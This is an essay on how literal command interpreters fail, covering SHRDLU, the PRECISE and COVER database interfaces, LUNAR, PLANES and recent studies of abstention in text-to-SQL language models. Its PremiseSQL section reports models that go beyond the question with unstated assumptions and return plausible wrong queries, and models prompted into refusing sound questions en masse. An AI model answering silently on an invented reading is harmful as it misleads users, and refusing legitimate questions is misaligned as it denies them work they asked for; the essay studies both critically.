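# Whether literal command interpreters fail safe or fail dangerously

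## What a literal command interpreter does and how it can fail

A literal command interpreter is a program that turns a sentence into a formal instruction and carries it out, without modelling the speaker's wider intentions. Anything the speaker took for granted and left unsaid is missing from the instruction. When the missing information matters, does the program tend to stop and leave things as they were, or go ahead and do damage?

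The best-known early program of this kind is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English on a teletype, and the program typed back and moved a simulated arm among toy blocks, pyramids and a box on a television screen. *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) prints a dialogue of 44 typed lines that begins with the command "pick up a big red block". A green block, which the command didn't mention, stood on top of the red one, so SHRDLU first found a free space for the green block and moved it there. It then picked up the red block and replied "OK".

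### From the sentence to the moving arm

The first part of the interpreter is the reader, which turns English into something the rest of the program can run. SHRDLU's reader has a parser with a large grammar of English and a set of routines for meaning. The two run side by side and repeatedly consult a database of facts about the scene. Even short words affect the result, because each word's dictionary entry is itself a little program. The entry for "the" can start a search for a single object that fits the description, whereas for "a big red block", any big red block will do.

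The reader produces the formal instruction, which in SHRDLU is a short program in a language called PLANNER. Winograd gives the code for "a red cube which supports a pyramid", which is essentially a list of conditions: some X1 is a block, X1 is red, X1 has equal sides, some X2 is a pyramid, X1 supports X2. PLANNER works down the list, and when a condition fails, it goes back to its last choice and tries another object. Similarly, "a big red block" becomes a search for an X that is a block, red and big, and the verb adds the goal that the arm should hold X. The instruction doesn't mention the green block or include a condition that the rest of the table be left alone.

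The planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes a stated goal true. Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* includes flow charts of two of the planner's procedures, CLEARTOP and GRASP. CLEARTOP clears off an object. It checks whether the object supports anything, calls another procedure, GET-RID-OF, on whatever it finds, and repeats until nothing is left on top. GRASP first tests whether the arm can handle the object, and fails if it can't. If the arm already holds the object, the goal is met. If the arm holds something else, GRASP must first call GET-RID-OF on that.

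Goals create subgoals. Suppose the arm is holding one block and is told to grasp another. At the deepest point, five goals are active at once: grasp the new block, get rid of the old one, put the old one on the table, put it at a certain spot, and move the hand to a certain spot. The speaker supplied only the first goal, and the procedures generated the other four.

The bottom layer is the action set, which covers everything the program can do and everything those actions can affect. SHRDLU's was tiny. Its arm could move, grasp and let go, and it could reach only the toys in the scene. To execute a command, SHRDLU ran the lowest-level steps in order and then printed "OK", which meant that the goal now held but gave no information about the rest of the table.

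### The green block

Moving the green block was a side effect, meaning a change that a plan causes but that is not part of its goal. Nine of the dialogue's 44 lines order the arm to do something physical. The arm carried out seven of these orders, and while carrying out at least four of them it moved something nobody had asked it to move.

SHRDLU could explain such moves afterwards because it kept parts of its tree of goals. In one stretch of the dialogue, the user asks why it picked up a green pyramid, and then keeps asking why. The answers move up the tree: to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a green one, to build the stack, and finally "because you asked me to". This describes the plan accurately, but the user had asked for a stack, not for anything to happen to the pyramid. Each step is justified entirely by the goal above it, and nothing in the chain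 weighs the step's drawbacks. The nearest thing to restraint comes earlier, when the command doesn't specify which green cube to use and the program picks the one with nothing on it, which saves a step and also disturbs less.

The user tells SHRDLU that the blue pyramid is "mine", and then claims every block that is not red, except anything that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU stores this and answers questions about it correctly. Yet Winograd's flow charts for CLEARTOP and GRASP, which move things, contain no test for ownership, so they make no use of this information about what a person might care about.

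None of this did any harm, because the blocks existed only on the screen and nobody needed the green block to stay where it was. SHRDLU never drove a real robot arm, as Winograd told Vendelø (2002) in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*. He had picked "a tiny bit of the world" so that he could give the program deep knowledge of it for research on language, not to make it safe. The planner did nothing to prevent harm either. If the green block had been a laboratory sample that must not move until morning, the same flow chart would have cleared it off in the same way and printed the same "OK".

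### Refusal, misreading, literal fulfilment

Refusal means that the program declines to act or asks for another wording. SHRDLU's second command was "grasp the pyramid". The scene had three pyramids and nothing indicated which was meant, so the program replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. The next command refers to the block that the arm is still holding, so nothing had moved. Refusal was part of the design, as Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, lists asking for clarification among the things the program does when context and physical knowledge do not settle what a sentence means. SHRDLU could also interrupt the user halfway through a line, as it did at the word "steeple", which was not in its dictionary.

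A command interpreter can also reject a command during planning, after parsing it successfully. SHRDLU parsed "Stack up two pyramids" but replied "I can't", and Winograd comments that the robot "tries and fails". Rejection at this stage differs slightly from rejection for an unknown word, because a program that acts while it searches for a plan may already have carried out some of the steps.

In a misreading, the program forms a valid but wrong formal instruction and acts on it. The printed dialogue contains no clear case, though the third command comes close. The user asks SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it is holding "and put it into the box". The second "it" could refer to either block. SHRDLU printed its assumption that the user meant the taller one and went ahead without waiting for an answer. The guess was right, but if it had been wrong, SHRDLU would have put the wrong block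 into the box, and the user could have seen why from the printed assumption.

A later command, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", could fail less visibly. Winograd explains that the parser first reads "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase and looks for such a pyramid in the scene. It finds none, so it moves on to the reading he wanted, in which the pyramid goes onto a block that is in the box. If a blue pyramid were already sitting on another block, the first reading would presumably succeed, and SHRDLU would put the pyramid in the box instead of on the block there and print "OK" without indicating that there was a second reading.

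In literal fulfilment, the program reads the words correctly but satisfies them in a way the speaker did not want. The dialogue has an example, or at least something close to one. At the user's request, SHRDLU stacks a green cube on a large red block and a little red cube on top. Three lines later the user says "put a small one onto the green cube which supports a pyramid", meaning a different green cube. Winograd's comment on this line is about grammar. He explains that "a small one" must mean a small block, because the user has just been talking about a large one. But the only small block of the five in the scene is the little red cube on top of the new stack, so SHRDLU takes it off and puts it on the other green cube. Later, to build a steeple, which the user has by then defined, SHRDLU clears that green cube, taking off the red cube and two pyramids.

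That was a failure only if the speaker wanted to keep the stack, and Winograd, who was demonstrating pronoun handling, evidently did not mind losing it. Literal fulfilment is hard to find in old transcripts because one has to know what the speaker wanted, and usually nobody wrote that down. Refusals are easier to find because they appear in the transcript, and misreadings can be found by comparing the sentence with the action.

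### When doing nothing is not safe

A command interpreter fails safe if its failure leaves the world no worse than before the command. Misreading and literal fulfilment both end in action, so whether they fail safe depends on what actions the interpreter can take. They nearly always do when it can only move toy blocks, but may not when it can act on other things. Both failures also look like success to the person typing the command.

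Refusing a command fails safe only if whatever is already happening is safe to continue. Refusal was safe in SHRDLU because the arm moved only while carrying out a command, so nothing was happening when the next one arrived. But suppose a real arm is pressing down on someone's hand, and the person shouts "halt" at a program whose dictionary has "stop" but not "halt". The program would report that it does not know the word, as SHRDLU did with "steeple", and the arm would keep pressing. The same problem arises with "let go", "close the valve", or any other command meant to end something that is getting worse. This is one reason to give a factory robot a stop button instead of relying on a verbal command to stop it.

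### How much the dialogue proves

SHRDLU received nine physical commands. It carried out seven, rejected one in the reader and one in the planner, and misread none. On these figures alone, it appears to either carry out a command correctly or reject it.

In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said that he had worked through the famous dialogue with his program SHRDLU very carefully, line by line. He said that someone who typed a question that wasn't in the dialogue had some chance of getting an answer, and a fairly good chance if the question was close in form and content to one that was. But he had never tried to get the program to the point where he could hand it to another person to move blocks with. The pressure at the time was to produce something to demonstrate.

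Winograd chose the sentences, some of them because they produced a refusal worth showing, so the two refusals out of nine reflect his selection. The lack of misreadings is even weaker evidence, because before publication he could repair or drop any line that went wrong. The person at the keyboard had also written the grammar, and so knew it far better than an ordinary user would.

People who later got the code running again ran into bugs, and *SHRDLU resurrection*, a web page about that effort, recommends rephrasing the input to get past them. In the published dialogue, the order for the three-piece stack begins "will you please". The revived program accepts the order only without those words, and even then the display shows just two blocks stacked. These may well be faults of the revival and not of the program Winograd ran in 1970, but a prepared demonstration leaves out cases like this,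 where the program accepts a command and produces the wrong result.

The flow charts for CLEARTOP and GRASP do not depend on which sentences Winograd picked, and they show that SHRDLU will move a block the user never mentioned whenever it is in the way. SHRDLU is therefore good evidence of how an interpreter of this type can fail, but it provides no evidence of how often. Estimating the frequency would require having people unfamiliar with the system use it and counting the failures.

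### The part that was missing

Winograd acknowledged that his program could not interpret a remark by working out what the speaker was trying to do. His example is "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke", where grammar does not settle what "it" refers to. If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, the table broke, because tools will not mend a bottle. If the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, the bottle broke, because polish will not fix a broken table.

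SHRDLU made what Winograd calls "only the most primitive use" of this sort of reasoning. It kept track of what the user had mentioned, and if one reading of a question would have the user asking for something their own earlier sentences already answered, it preferred another reading. Strictly speaking, that is a human model, a representation of what people believe, want or will do, used to predict them. But it is a very small one, which covers only what the user knows and only helps to choose between readings of a question. SHRDLU could not use it to predict whether the user would like the stack left standing.

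Winograd describes an utterance as a kind of program that runs inside the hearer. He points out that an intelligent hearer may do something quite different from what the speaker intended, depending on what it knows, what it expects of the speaker and what its own goals are. His program SHRDLU had no goals except those people typed in.

Some people hope to make powerful AI safer by leaving out most of its model of human minds, as in the proposal for a "behaviorist genie". Others expect the result to be a literal genie that grants the wording of a wish by any means that fits. SHRDLU and the programs that followed it had almost no model of human minds, so their failures offer one of the few chances to check either expectation against working programs.

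## Refusal: how a parser declines what it cannot read

SHRDLU stopped at the word "steeple" because Winograd had written it to stop at words it did not know. A program can instead skip the unknown word and build an instruction from the rest, as at least two database interfaces from around 2000 did.

A database interface turns a typed question into a query in SQL, the standard database query language, and returns the result. A wrong query of this kind leaves the database intact, but the user gets a wrong answer that looks right and may act on it. Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, compare such an interface to a mouse that usually responds to a click but occasionally sends the user to a random spot. They thought users would tolerate a program that reports when it cannot interpret a question, but would abandon one that misinterprets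 it. So they built PRECISE, which answers a question only if it can match every word to the database under strict rules, and otherwise asks the user to rephrase.

### What counts as a readable question

The rules start from the parts of a database: a relation is a table, such as Restaurants; an attribute is a column, such as Cuisine; and a value is an entry in a column, such as French. A token is a set of word stems that matches one of these elements, so "require experience" and "need experience" are both tokens for a column called Required Experience. PRECISE builds its lexicon, the list of tokens and what they match, from the names in the database and synonyms from a general dictionary. Question words like "what" count as values and stand for whatever the user wants to find out. PRECISE removes small words such as "the" as meaningless, whereas SHRDLU used them.

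A complete tokenization assigns each remaining word in the question to exactly one token. If the lexicon lacks any of these words, no complete tokenization exists and PRECISE stops. This is deliberate, since a single unknown word can change what a question means.

A valid mapping then links the tokens to database elements under four conditions:

- Each token matches one element, and no two tokens share an element.
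- Each column named in the question pairs with a value that belongs in that column, and the parser must have found the two words grammatically attached.
- A value whose column goes unnamed gets an implicit one ("French" implies Cuisine), and no column serves twice.
- Each table named in the question pairs with an attached column or value from that table.

A question is semantically tractable if it has a complete tokenization with no repeated tokens and at least one question word, and if that tokenization has a valid mapping. The definition is relative to a particular lexicon and a particular set of attachments from the parser, so the same question can be tractable for one database and not for another. (It is also a simplified version. The working program handles some questions with repeated tokens, negation and aggregates.)

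### "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?"

Popescu and colleagues work through this question for a database with one table, JOB, whose columns are Description, Platform and Company. PRECISE drops the small words and keeps five tokens: "what", "HP", "job", "Unix" and "system". "Job" names the table, and "system" is a synonym for Platform. The other three are value tokens. "What" stands for an unknown Description and "Unix" is a platform, but "HP" is ambiguous because the database lists it as both a company and a platform.

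PRECISE decides this by treating the match as a problem of flow through pipes. One unit of flow can enter at each value token. It passes through a matching database value and then through that value's column, which can carry only one unit. It then leaves by one of two exits. The exit for columns that the question names has a capacity equal to the number of attribute tokens, here 1 ("system"). The exit for implicit columns has a capacity equal to the number of value tokens minus the number of attribute tokens, here 3 − 1 = 2. A reading works only if all three units get through.

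| Value token | If HP is a company | If HP is a platform |
|---|---|---|
| what | Description (implicit) | Description (implicit) |
| HP | Company (implicit) | Platform (named by "system") |
| Unix | Platform (named by "system") | blocked, because Platform is full |
| Total flow | 3 | 2 |

Matching "HP" to the platform would leave "Unix" unmatched, so a standard maximum-flow algorithm matches "HP" to the company instead. PRECISE then checks that "job" belongs to the right table and that the parse attaches "HP" to "job" and "Unix" to "system". Only then does it write the query, which asks for the Description of every job where Company is HP and Platform is Unix.

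Sometimes a question has more than one valid reading. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", "systems analyst" could be a job title, or "systems" could be an area of work and "analyst" the title. PRECISE finds both readings and, if they lead to different SQL queries, asks the user to choose.

### The guarantee

According to the theorem in the 2003 paper, PRECISE is sound and complete for every semantically tractable question, given a lexicon and a set of attachments. This means that it returns only valid mappings (soundness) and returns all of them (completeness). Completeness reveals when a question is ambiguous. A program that stopped at the first reading that worked, as SHRDLU's parser would presumably have done with the blue pyramid, would not detect a second one.

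Under the corollary, PRECISE outputs every distinct SQL reading of a question if the question is tractable and rejects it if not. It never drops the difficult part of a question and answers the rest. The matching rules determine when it refuses, so it does not need to estimate its own confidence.

### Tests against two programs that skip words

A program that rejected nearly everything would satisfy the corollary but be useless. Popescu and colleagues therefore tested PRECISE on several hundred English questions about each of three databases. University students had asked the questions for earlier work by Raymond Mooney's group at the University of Texas, and an expert had written the correct SQL for each. PRECISE's recall, the share of questions it found tractable and answered, was 97% for the restaurant database, 77.5% for geography and 88% for jobs. Its precision, the share of those answers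 that were right, was 100% on all three.

PRECISE's refusals were appropriate. It rejected "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because its lexicon did not include the word "neighborhood". It rejected a question about the population density of major cities because the database had densities only for states. A program less strict about matching might have given the density of the states those cities are in.

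The comparison programs were Microsoft's English Query, a commercial product, and an interface that learned from example questions paired with queries. *Using Multiple Clause Constructors in Inductive Logic Programming for Semantic Parsing* (Tang and Mooney, 2001) describes the learned interface. Both programs declined some questions, but when they failed to parse part of a question, they ignored that part and answered the rest, which produced wrong answers. English Query also mistook county names for city names. It had far lower precision than PRECISE and answered fewer questions, even though an undergraduate had spent over 15 hours per database customising it. The learned interface came closer to PRECISE's performance, answering slightly more questions but with lower precision, by a statistically significant margin on geography and jobs.

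To test the effect of a different question style, Popescu's group collected 70 new questions per database from graduate students at the University of Washington. The learned interface's precision fell by 5.6% on average, while PRECISE still made no mistakes. Several hundred answers without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about one in a hundred. Still, all three programs had the same databases and questions, so the gap between PRECISE and the two word-skipping programs is strong evidence that a program's design determines whether it fails by refusing or by misreading.

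### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem holds "given a lexicon" and "given an attachment function", and either may be wrong. According to *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues), if PRECISE lacks some constraint on grammar or meaning, it can produce extra readings that pass as valid. If a user uses a word differently from the lexicon, PRECISE will misread the question.

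The parser in PRECISE often attached phrases to the wrong words. It had learned from newspaper text, and when Popescu's group gave it questions about flights from ATIS, a standard test set, it mistook "list" for a noun. In "What are flights from Boston to Chicago on Monday?" it attached "on Monday" to "Chicago" instead of "flights". With this parser, the small set of queries PRECISE returned included the correct one for only 61.9% of 448 questions. This rose to 94.0% when the group retrained the parser on 150 labelled questions and let PRECISE override attachments that conflicted with its lexicon, which allowed a day to modify a flight but not a city. With parses corrected by hand, it was 95.8%. When PRECISE had to commit to a single query, the 94.0% fell to about 89%, so some of its reliability came from being able to ask the user which query was meant.

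COVER, a later program that extends the same theory, shows how much a parser may have to ask the user. In *COVER*, Minock (2017) reports that the program handled 780 of 880 geography questions, or 89%, against PRECISE's 77%, and that the right reading was always in the set it produced. But the set had 7.59 readings on average, with a median of 2. Without a theorem prover to merge equivalent queries, the average was 19.65. Minock also tried to extend the rules to questions such as "What are the states with the most cities?" but gave up. The word "most" was especially troublesome. In many cases the extended rules let in false readings and missed the right one, so the program began to misread questions it would otherwise have refused.

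Even with a perfect lexicon and a perfect parse, a valid reading can miss what the user meant. Someone looking for work on HP machines that run Unix, for example, could easily type the HP question. PRECISE rules that reading out because the Platform column can serve only once, a limit that comes from the table rather than from the person asking. The only valid query left returns jobs at HP. Minock states the missing premise, that "the user's mental model matches the database", but neither PRECISE nor COVER checks it. COVER's nearest equivalent is a rule, based on Grice's principles of conversation, that discards any query whose answer is already in the question, which gives it about as much of a model of the user as SHRDLU had.

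Popescu's group also built EXACT, which put PRECISE in front of a planner to control household appliances. In that system, a valid but unintended reading would lead to an action.

### Charging for wrong answers

In current text-to-SQL systems, a language model receives the question and the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns, and writes a query one piece at a time. Unlike a parser that must match every word, the model can write a query that runs even when a word corresponds to nothing in the schema, so refusal requires some other mechanism.

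For a long time the standard tests gave developers little reason to care about refusal, because they contained only answerable questions and counted correct answers. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which half the questions had no correct query. Some asked for a column that the database might have but didn't, such as the number of members in an orchestra. Others asked for something SQL cannot do, such as working out which features influence attendance. Still others required knowledge from outside the database, such as the advantages diversity brings to an orchestra.

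The scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct query and 1 point for refusing an unanswerable question. Refusing an answerable question earns 0. A wrong query, or any query for an unanswerable question, loses c points. The tester sets c according to how much damage a wrong answer would do. With c = 0, guessing carries no penalty. With c = 10, one error cancels ten successes. With c equal to the number of questions, one error outweighs all the points the other questions can earn. The ATIS evaluations of the early 1990s had already penalized wrong answers.

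Always refusing scores 50% on this test whatever the penalty. Lee's group tried 14 methods on four datasets. With a penalty of c = 10, only two of the 56 results beat 50%, at 51.4% and 50.1%, and the 50.1% came from a method that refused all but about one question. One pipeline scored 88.9% on flight questions without a penalty and −2.5% with this one. The models date from early 2024, but the experiment showed how much wrong output the usual accuracy score hid.

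A competition on hospital records that year used the same rule to choose its winner. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 1,167 questions, 20% of them unanswerable, based on a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital. The winning team scored 88.17% with no penalty, 81.32% with c = 10 and −711.83% at the strictest setting. A system that refused every question would have scored 20% at that setting.

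Only a few mistakes produced the very low last number. The scores imply that the winners gave 8 wrong answers and refused 130 of the 934 answerable questions. Like PRECISE, their system made far more needless refusals than errors, but it needed fine-tuning on thousands of labelled questions about the same database. The team also trained its model further on labels it had generated itself for unanswerable questions. The organisers caution that this kind of test-time tuning suits a fixed benchmark and may not carry over to live use. The last-placed team was the only one that did no fine-tuning. Its scores imply 849 wrong answers, and it would have scored higher by refusing every question.

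### How often current models refuse

Those teams set out to build systems that refuse. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, instead measured how 16 recent models handle flawed questions without such preparation. They took 1,800 sound questions from two standard benchmarks and made a flawed version of each, for example by making it ambiguous, adding contradictory conditions or removing a column it needed. In separate prompts, they simply asked for SQL, warned that the question might contain errors, or stated that it did. Every prompt allowed the model to return an empty query.

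| Prompt | Abstention score, flawed questions | Share of flaws detected | Share of sound questions given a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.177 | 0.319 | 0.988 |
| "May contain errors" | 0.635 | 0.672 | 0.903 |
| "Contains errors" | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.523 |

The abstention score runs from 0, where the model always writes a misleading query, to 1, where it never does. Under the plain request, the models mostly wrote the query anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 detected the most flaws, but still only 49.2% of them, up from 28.1% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models improved from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash detected only 24.7%, against 42.2% for the older V3.2.

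Telling the models that the question is flawed makes them refuse sound questions as well as flawed ones. On average, they then wrote queries for barely half of the sound questions. Qwen3.5-397B abstained almost perfectly on flawed questions but also refused 99.6% of sound ones, so it was mostly following the prompt. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still wrote queries for 94.1% of sound questions. The milder warning is clearly better, but its results are uneven. With it, the models detected 97% of internal contradictions but only 24% of ambiguous questions and 19% of those whose intent was unclear.

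The contrast with PRECISE is sharpest when a request is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues give the example of a request for "person with id 5" in a database that has no table of persons. A model may silently take "person" to mean "actor" and write a query that runs. PRECISE would refuse if its lexicon linked the word to no database element, and would ask the user if there were several possible readings. It would go ahead only if the lexicon linked the word to a single element, and then it could make the same mistake as the model.

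The models failed mainly by supplying an assumption of this kind. Lin's group examined 8,000 failures and found an unsupported interpretation or value in 72.6% of them. When a model declared a flawed question invalid, it abstained completely 94% of the time, and when it declared one valid, it wrote SQL 99.9% of the time. So the weak point is detecting the flaw, and a general instruction to be careful does not reliably fix that.

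This complicates the idea that giving an interpreter more knowledge of people would make it safer. A language model has learned a lot about what people tend to mean, so it can handle wording that PRECISE rejects. But the same knowledge lets it fill a gap that should have stopped it. In the terms used for SHRDLU, a refusal has become a misreading, and the user sees only a plausible answer. The test is limited because another language model wrote the flaws to fit a list of types, and real users' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

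### What calibrated refusal costs

Developers can add a separate check that decides whether to let the model answer. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested 800 questions over eight databases and found that whether a query ran and returned rows predicted its correctness no better than chance. Asking the model several times and measuring agreement helped a little. Given one right and one wrong query, agreement ranked the right one higher 67.5% of the time. It was weakest on simple questions, where the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

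The best check combined the outputs of two language models from different companies, each shown the question and the query. That raised the figure to 82%. Richardson then combined all the signals to set thresholds for refusing. With a target of at most 20% errors among the answers given, the system answered 9% of questions and got 14% of those wrong. With a 30% target it answered 27% of questions and got 24% of those wrong, and with a 40% target it answered 58% and got 38% of those wrong.

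Some refusals are unavoidable. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the user will accept errors in at most a share α of answers. Even a perfect check, which blocks only wrong queries, leaves just the share 1 − μ that are correct. Since these must make up at least 1 − α of the answers, the system can answer at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) of the questions and must refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites this bound from earlier work. Richardson's model, GPT-4o-mini, was wrong on 55% of the questions, so with α at 20%, a system with a perfect check could have answered about 56% of them. The real system answered 9%, mostly because its check could not reliably identify wrong answers. A stronger model would have a much lower μ, so a current system would need to refuse fewer questions than these figures suggest.

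*Conformal* methods offer a guarantee instead of an estimate. They use questions with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps the expected rate of wrong answers on similar questions under a stated limit. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) applies the idea to the points where a model's output could branch. Liu and colleagues used it more simply by having a model write fifty queries for each question, grouping the ones that returned the same result, and answering only when the largest group was big enough. They set the limit at wrong answers on 10% of all questions and counted refusals as harmless.

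Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two models without seeing the automatic labels. The real rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. The guarantee had failed because of how the calibration data defined "wrong". The usual procedure runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and counts the model as correct if the results match. But two quite different queries can return the same result on one set of data. In a pilot, Liu's group found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries returned identical results on the benchmark's own database. Only 3 of those pairs still matched on a larger suite of test databases.

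Calibrating with the larger suite made the systems refuse more. At the 10% limit, they answered 74% to 92% of questions, which for three of the four models was 14 to 17 points less than before. At a 5% limit, those three could answer 56% to 63%. That coverage is usable, but the experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers the suite had accepted. They also judged some of the benchmark's reference queries to be defective, and Liu's group estimates that such defects affect about 17.5% of the questions. PRECISE's perfect score also depended on matching reference queries, so it may have had a similar weakness.

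A system can also check a question before the model writes anything. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a language model's internal activations after it has processed the question and schema, and to block questions that look unanswerable. They argue that telling the model to refuse if unsure fails exactly when the model has already invented a plausible reading, and that comparing several candidate queries may mean running suspect ones. Their check reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 88.5% on four benchmarks, one of them a reading-comprehension test with no database, and added only around 2 milliseconds. They trained it separately for each dataset, so it may not work as well on a database it has not seen. Even so, a model's activations seem to contain evidence of a mismatch that often isn't reflected in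 its written answer.

### Keeping the language model outside

All these checks estimate whether a candidate answer, or a question, can be trusted. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, calls this statistical abstention and argues for returning to structural abstention, where the system has no means of expressing a question it cannot answer. PRECISE is an early example of the structural approach. Wu's design keeps a language model for conversation but gives it no role in producing the value. The model interprets the user's input and prompts for missing details. A fixed program then looks for a match in a limited set of question types and declines if it finds none. If it finds one, it restates the question in ordinary language and builds the query only after the user agrees. The same question always produces the same query.

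The confirmation step addresses a weakness that PRECISE's theorem leaves open, because a user who sees "jobs at the company HP, on the Unix platform" can object before any answer appears. Wu led a system of this kind at Apple between 2021 and 2024 but publishes no figures on its accuracy or on how many questions it declined, so the effect on coverage is unknown. The step also protects users only if they read the restated question and notice what is wrong with it. A sales manager who asks which store "sold the most" of a product and agrees to "the store with the highest sales last week" may still get revenue when she wanted units.

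## Misreading: what tests with real users counted

David Waltz's group at the University of Illinois built PLANES in the 1970s to answer typed questions about military aircraft records. The system printed an English version of each query and waited for the user to approve it before answering. PLANES is also one of the few early interfaces tested by letting outsiders type what they liked and then counting refusals and wrong readings separately. The best-known test of the decade came earlier, and its published figures combine refusals with wrong readings.

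### Moon rocks in 1971

LUNAR answered questions about chemical analyses of the rocks Apollo 11 brought back. William Woods and his colleagues at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built it for NASA so that a geologist could ask about aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing the database's codes for either. They demonstrated it at a lunar science conference in January 1971. According to Johnson (1985), in *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, geologists gave it 111 requests over about three days.

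*Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) reports that LUNAR understood and answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in coding the dictionary, and 10% because of significant problems in parsing or interpretation. These categories give the cause of each failure, but not whether the geologist saw a refusal or a wrong answer.

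Woods's account of the program describes three kinds of refusal. When a question contained a word missing from the dictionary, LUNAR identified the word and let the user change it. When LUNAR could parse a sentence but not interpret it, it printed the first phrase it could not interpret. When it could not parse the sentence at all, it reported only that, because the parser had tried many partial readings and could not determine which was closest to correct. In a later talk, *The Right Tools*, Woods (2010) recalled that most of the failures came from simple errors or from missing dictionary entries or rules. A missing entry normally produces a refusal, so most of the two dozen or so failures at the conference were probably refusals.

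The figures don't settle the question, though, because a wrong dictionary entry, unlike a missing one, can lead to a query that runs and returns the wrong data. Some of LUNAR's rules were also too loose. It accepted "the concentration of silicon over S10046", although "over" belongs with averages and S10046 is a single sample. Woods thought this did little harm in a narrow subject with simple sentences, but he warned that loose rules could give more complicated sentences a meaning nobody intended. LUNAR had no general way to judge which of two readings was more plausible.

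The test conditions also favored the program. Woods's group excluded comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions that were not about the contents of the database. Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, a doctoral thesis on how to test such programs, points out that an assigned typist entered the geologists' requests, which removed most spelling, punctuation and abbreviation problems from the test.

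People who were not geologists did worse. Johnson describes a psychology student who had to ask five questions before finding one that LUNAR could interpret. The student's first question was "What is the average weight of all your samples?" LUNAR's grammar did not cover "all your", its database held no weights, and it had no concept of ownership. Geologists avoided such questions without trying because they knew what a table of rock analyses was likely to contain. The 78% therefore reflects their expertise as well as LUNAR's ability. Woods himself said the numbers needed "several grains of salt".

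### Questions that look alike

Tennant opens his review of testing practice with twelve sample questions for PLANES and asks the reader to guess which ones it handled. PLANES interpreted five correctly and misinterpreted seven. The table lists the five beside six of the failures. "NOR hours" are the hours a plane was "not operationally ready", or out of service.

| Read correctly | Read incorrectly | Reason for the failure |
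|---|---|---|
| How many NOR hours did plane 3 have in June '73 | How many hours did plane 3 have of NOR | PLANES needed each noun phrase in one piece |
| (same question) | Give me the hours of NOR that it had in June '73 | The programmers forgot to include "hours of NOR" |
| What types of aircraft are there | What planes do you know about | The first had a canned reply, and nobody had written one for the second |
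| Let my favorite plane mean plane 7 | Now I want to talk about A7's | With a few exceptions, PLANES took every sentence to be a database query |
| How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970 | How many flights did plane 3 perform in May | PLANES took "perform" to mean a maintenance action |
| Give me the NOR hours and number of flights for planes 2,3,4 | Give me the NOR hours for plane 3 for March 2 and 3 | PLANES could represent a list of planes but not a list of dates |

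A user could not have worked out these boundaries just by using the system. Some of the failures were slips that a programmer could fix in minutes, while others came from the basic design.

Unlike LUNAR, which parsed whole sentences, PLANES picked out phrases of kinds it knew, such as a plane, a time period or a type of maintenance. It compared the set of phrases, regardless of order, with stored patterns of reasonable queries. If the user asked "What maintenances were performed on plane 48?" without giving a date, PLANES could take the date from the previous question. It could also skip words it did not recognise, on the assumption that they were unimportant.

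These shortcuts work well when the subject leaves only one sensible way to combine the pieces. "Flights", "plane 3" and a date can hardly mean anything except the number of flights that plane 3 made that day. Tennant's counterexample is a legal database, where an unordered set containing "sued", "Mary" and "Susan" would not show who sued whom. Each shortcut lets the program continue where a stricter program would stop.

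### What fourteen trainee mechanics typed

For his main test, Tennant recruited 14 students from the university's Aviation Institute. All were pilots a few weeks away from qualifying to maintain airframes and engines. They received a short description of the data but no advice on how to phrase a question. Tennant presented most of the task as blank tables and graphs to fill in, so that his wording would not influence theirs.

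The students typed 429 utterances. Tennant excluded 27 that hit software bugs unrelated to language, leaving 402. PLANES processed 68.4% of these properly and 29.1% improperly, and could not interpret 2.5%. That comes to about 117 wrong readings and 10 refusals.

Some of the 117 may not have been misreadings. Tennant judged the responses himself, and "improperly processed" covers any inappropriate response, including responses to muddled questions that a person might also have misunderstood. He also does not say how he classified clarification dialogues that PLANES started and that went badly. Even if a good part of the 117 belonged elsewhere, wrong readings would still outnumber refusals several times over.

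One component of PLANES looked for fixed phrases at the start of a sentence and did not check whether the sentence continued. A student who asked for the time taken for flight over five days in June 1973 therefore got the time of day. Another asked which malfunctions aircraft 4 had had during one week and got a list of every malfunction code in the system. When a student asked whether plane 4 had flown "only three missions", PLANES also ignored "only" and treated "three" as a malfunction code.

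These errors are easy to spot, and the students seem to have spotted most of them. Wrong answers accounted for less than 10% of the points they lost on the problems. They lost most of the other points because they ran out of time, or because they could not get the data and knew it. PLANES took 68 seconds on average to respond, so each misreading took up a noticeable part of a session of at most two hours.

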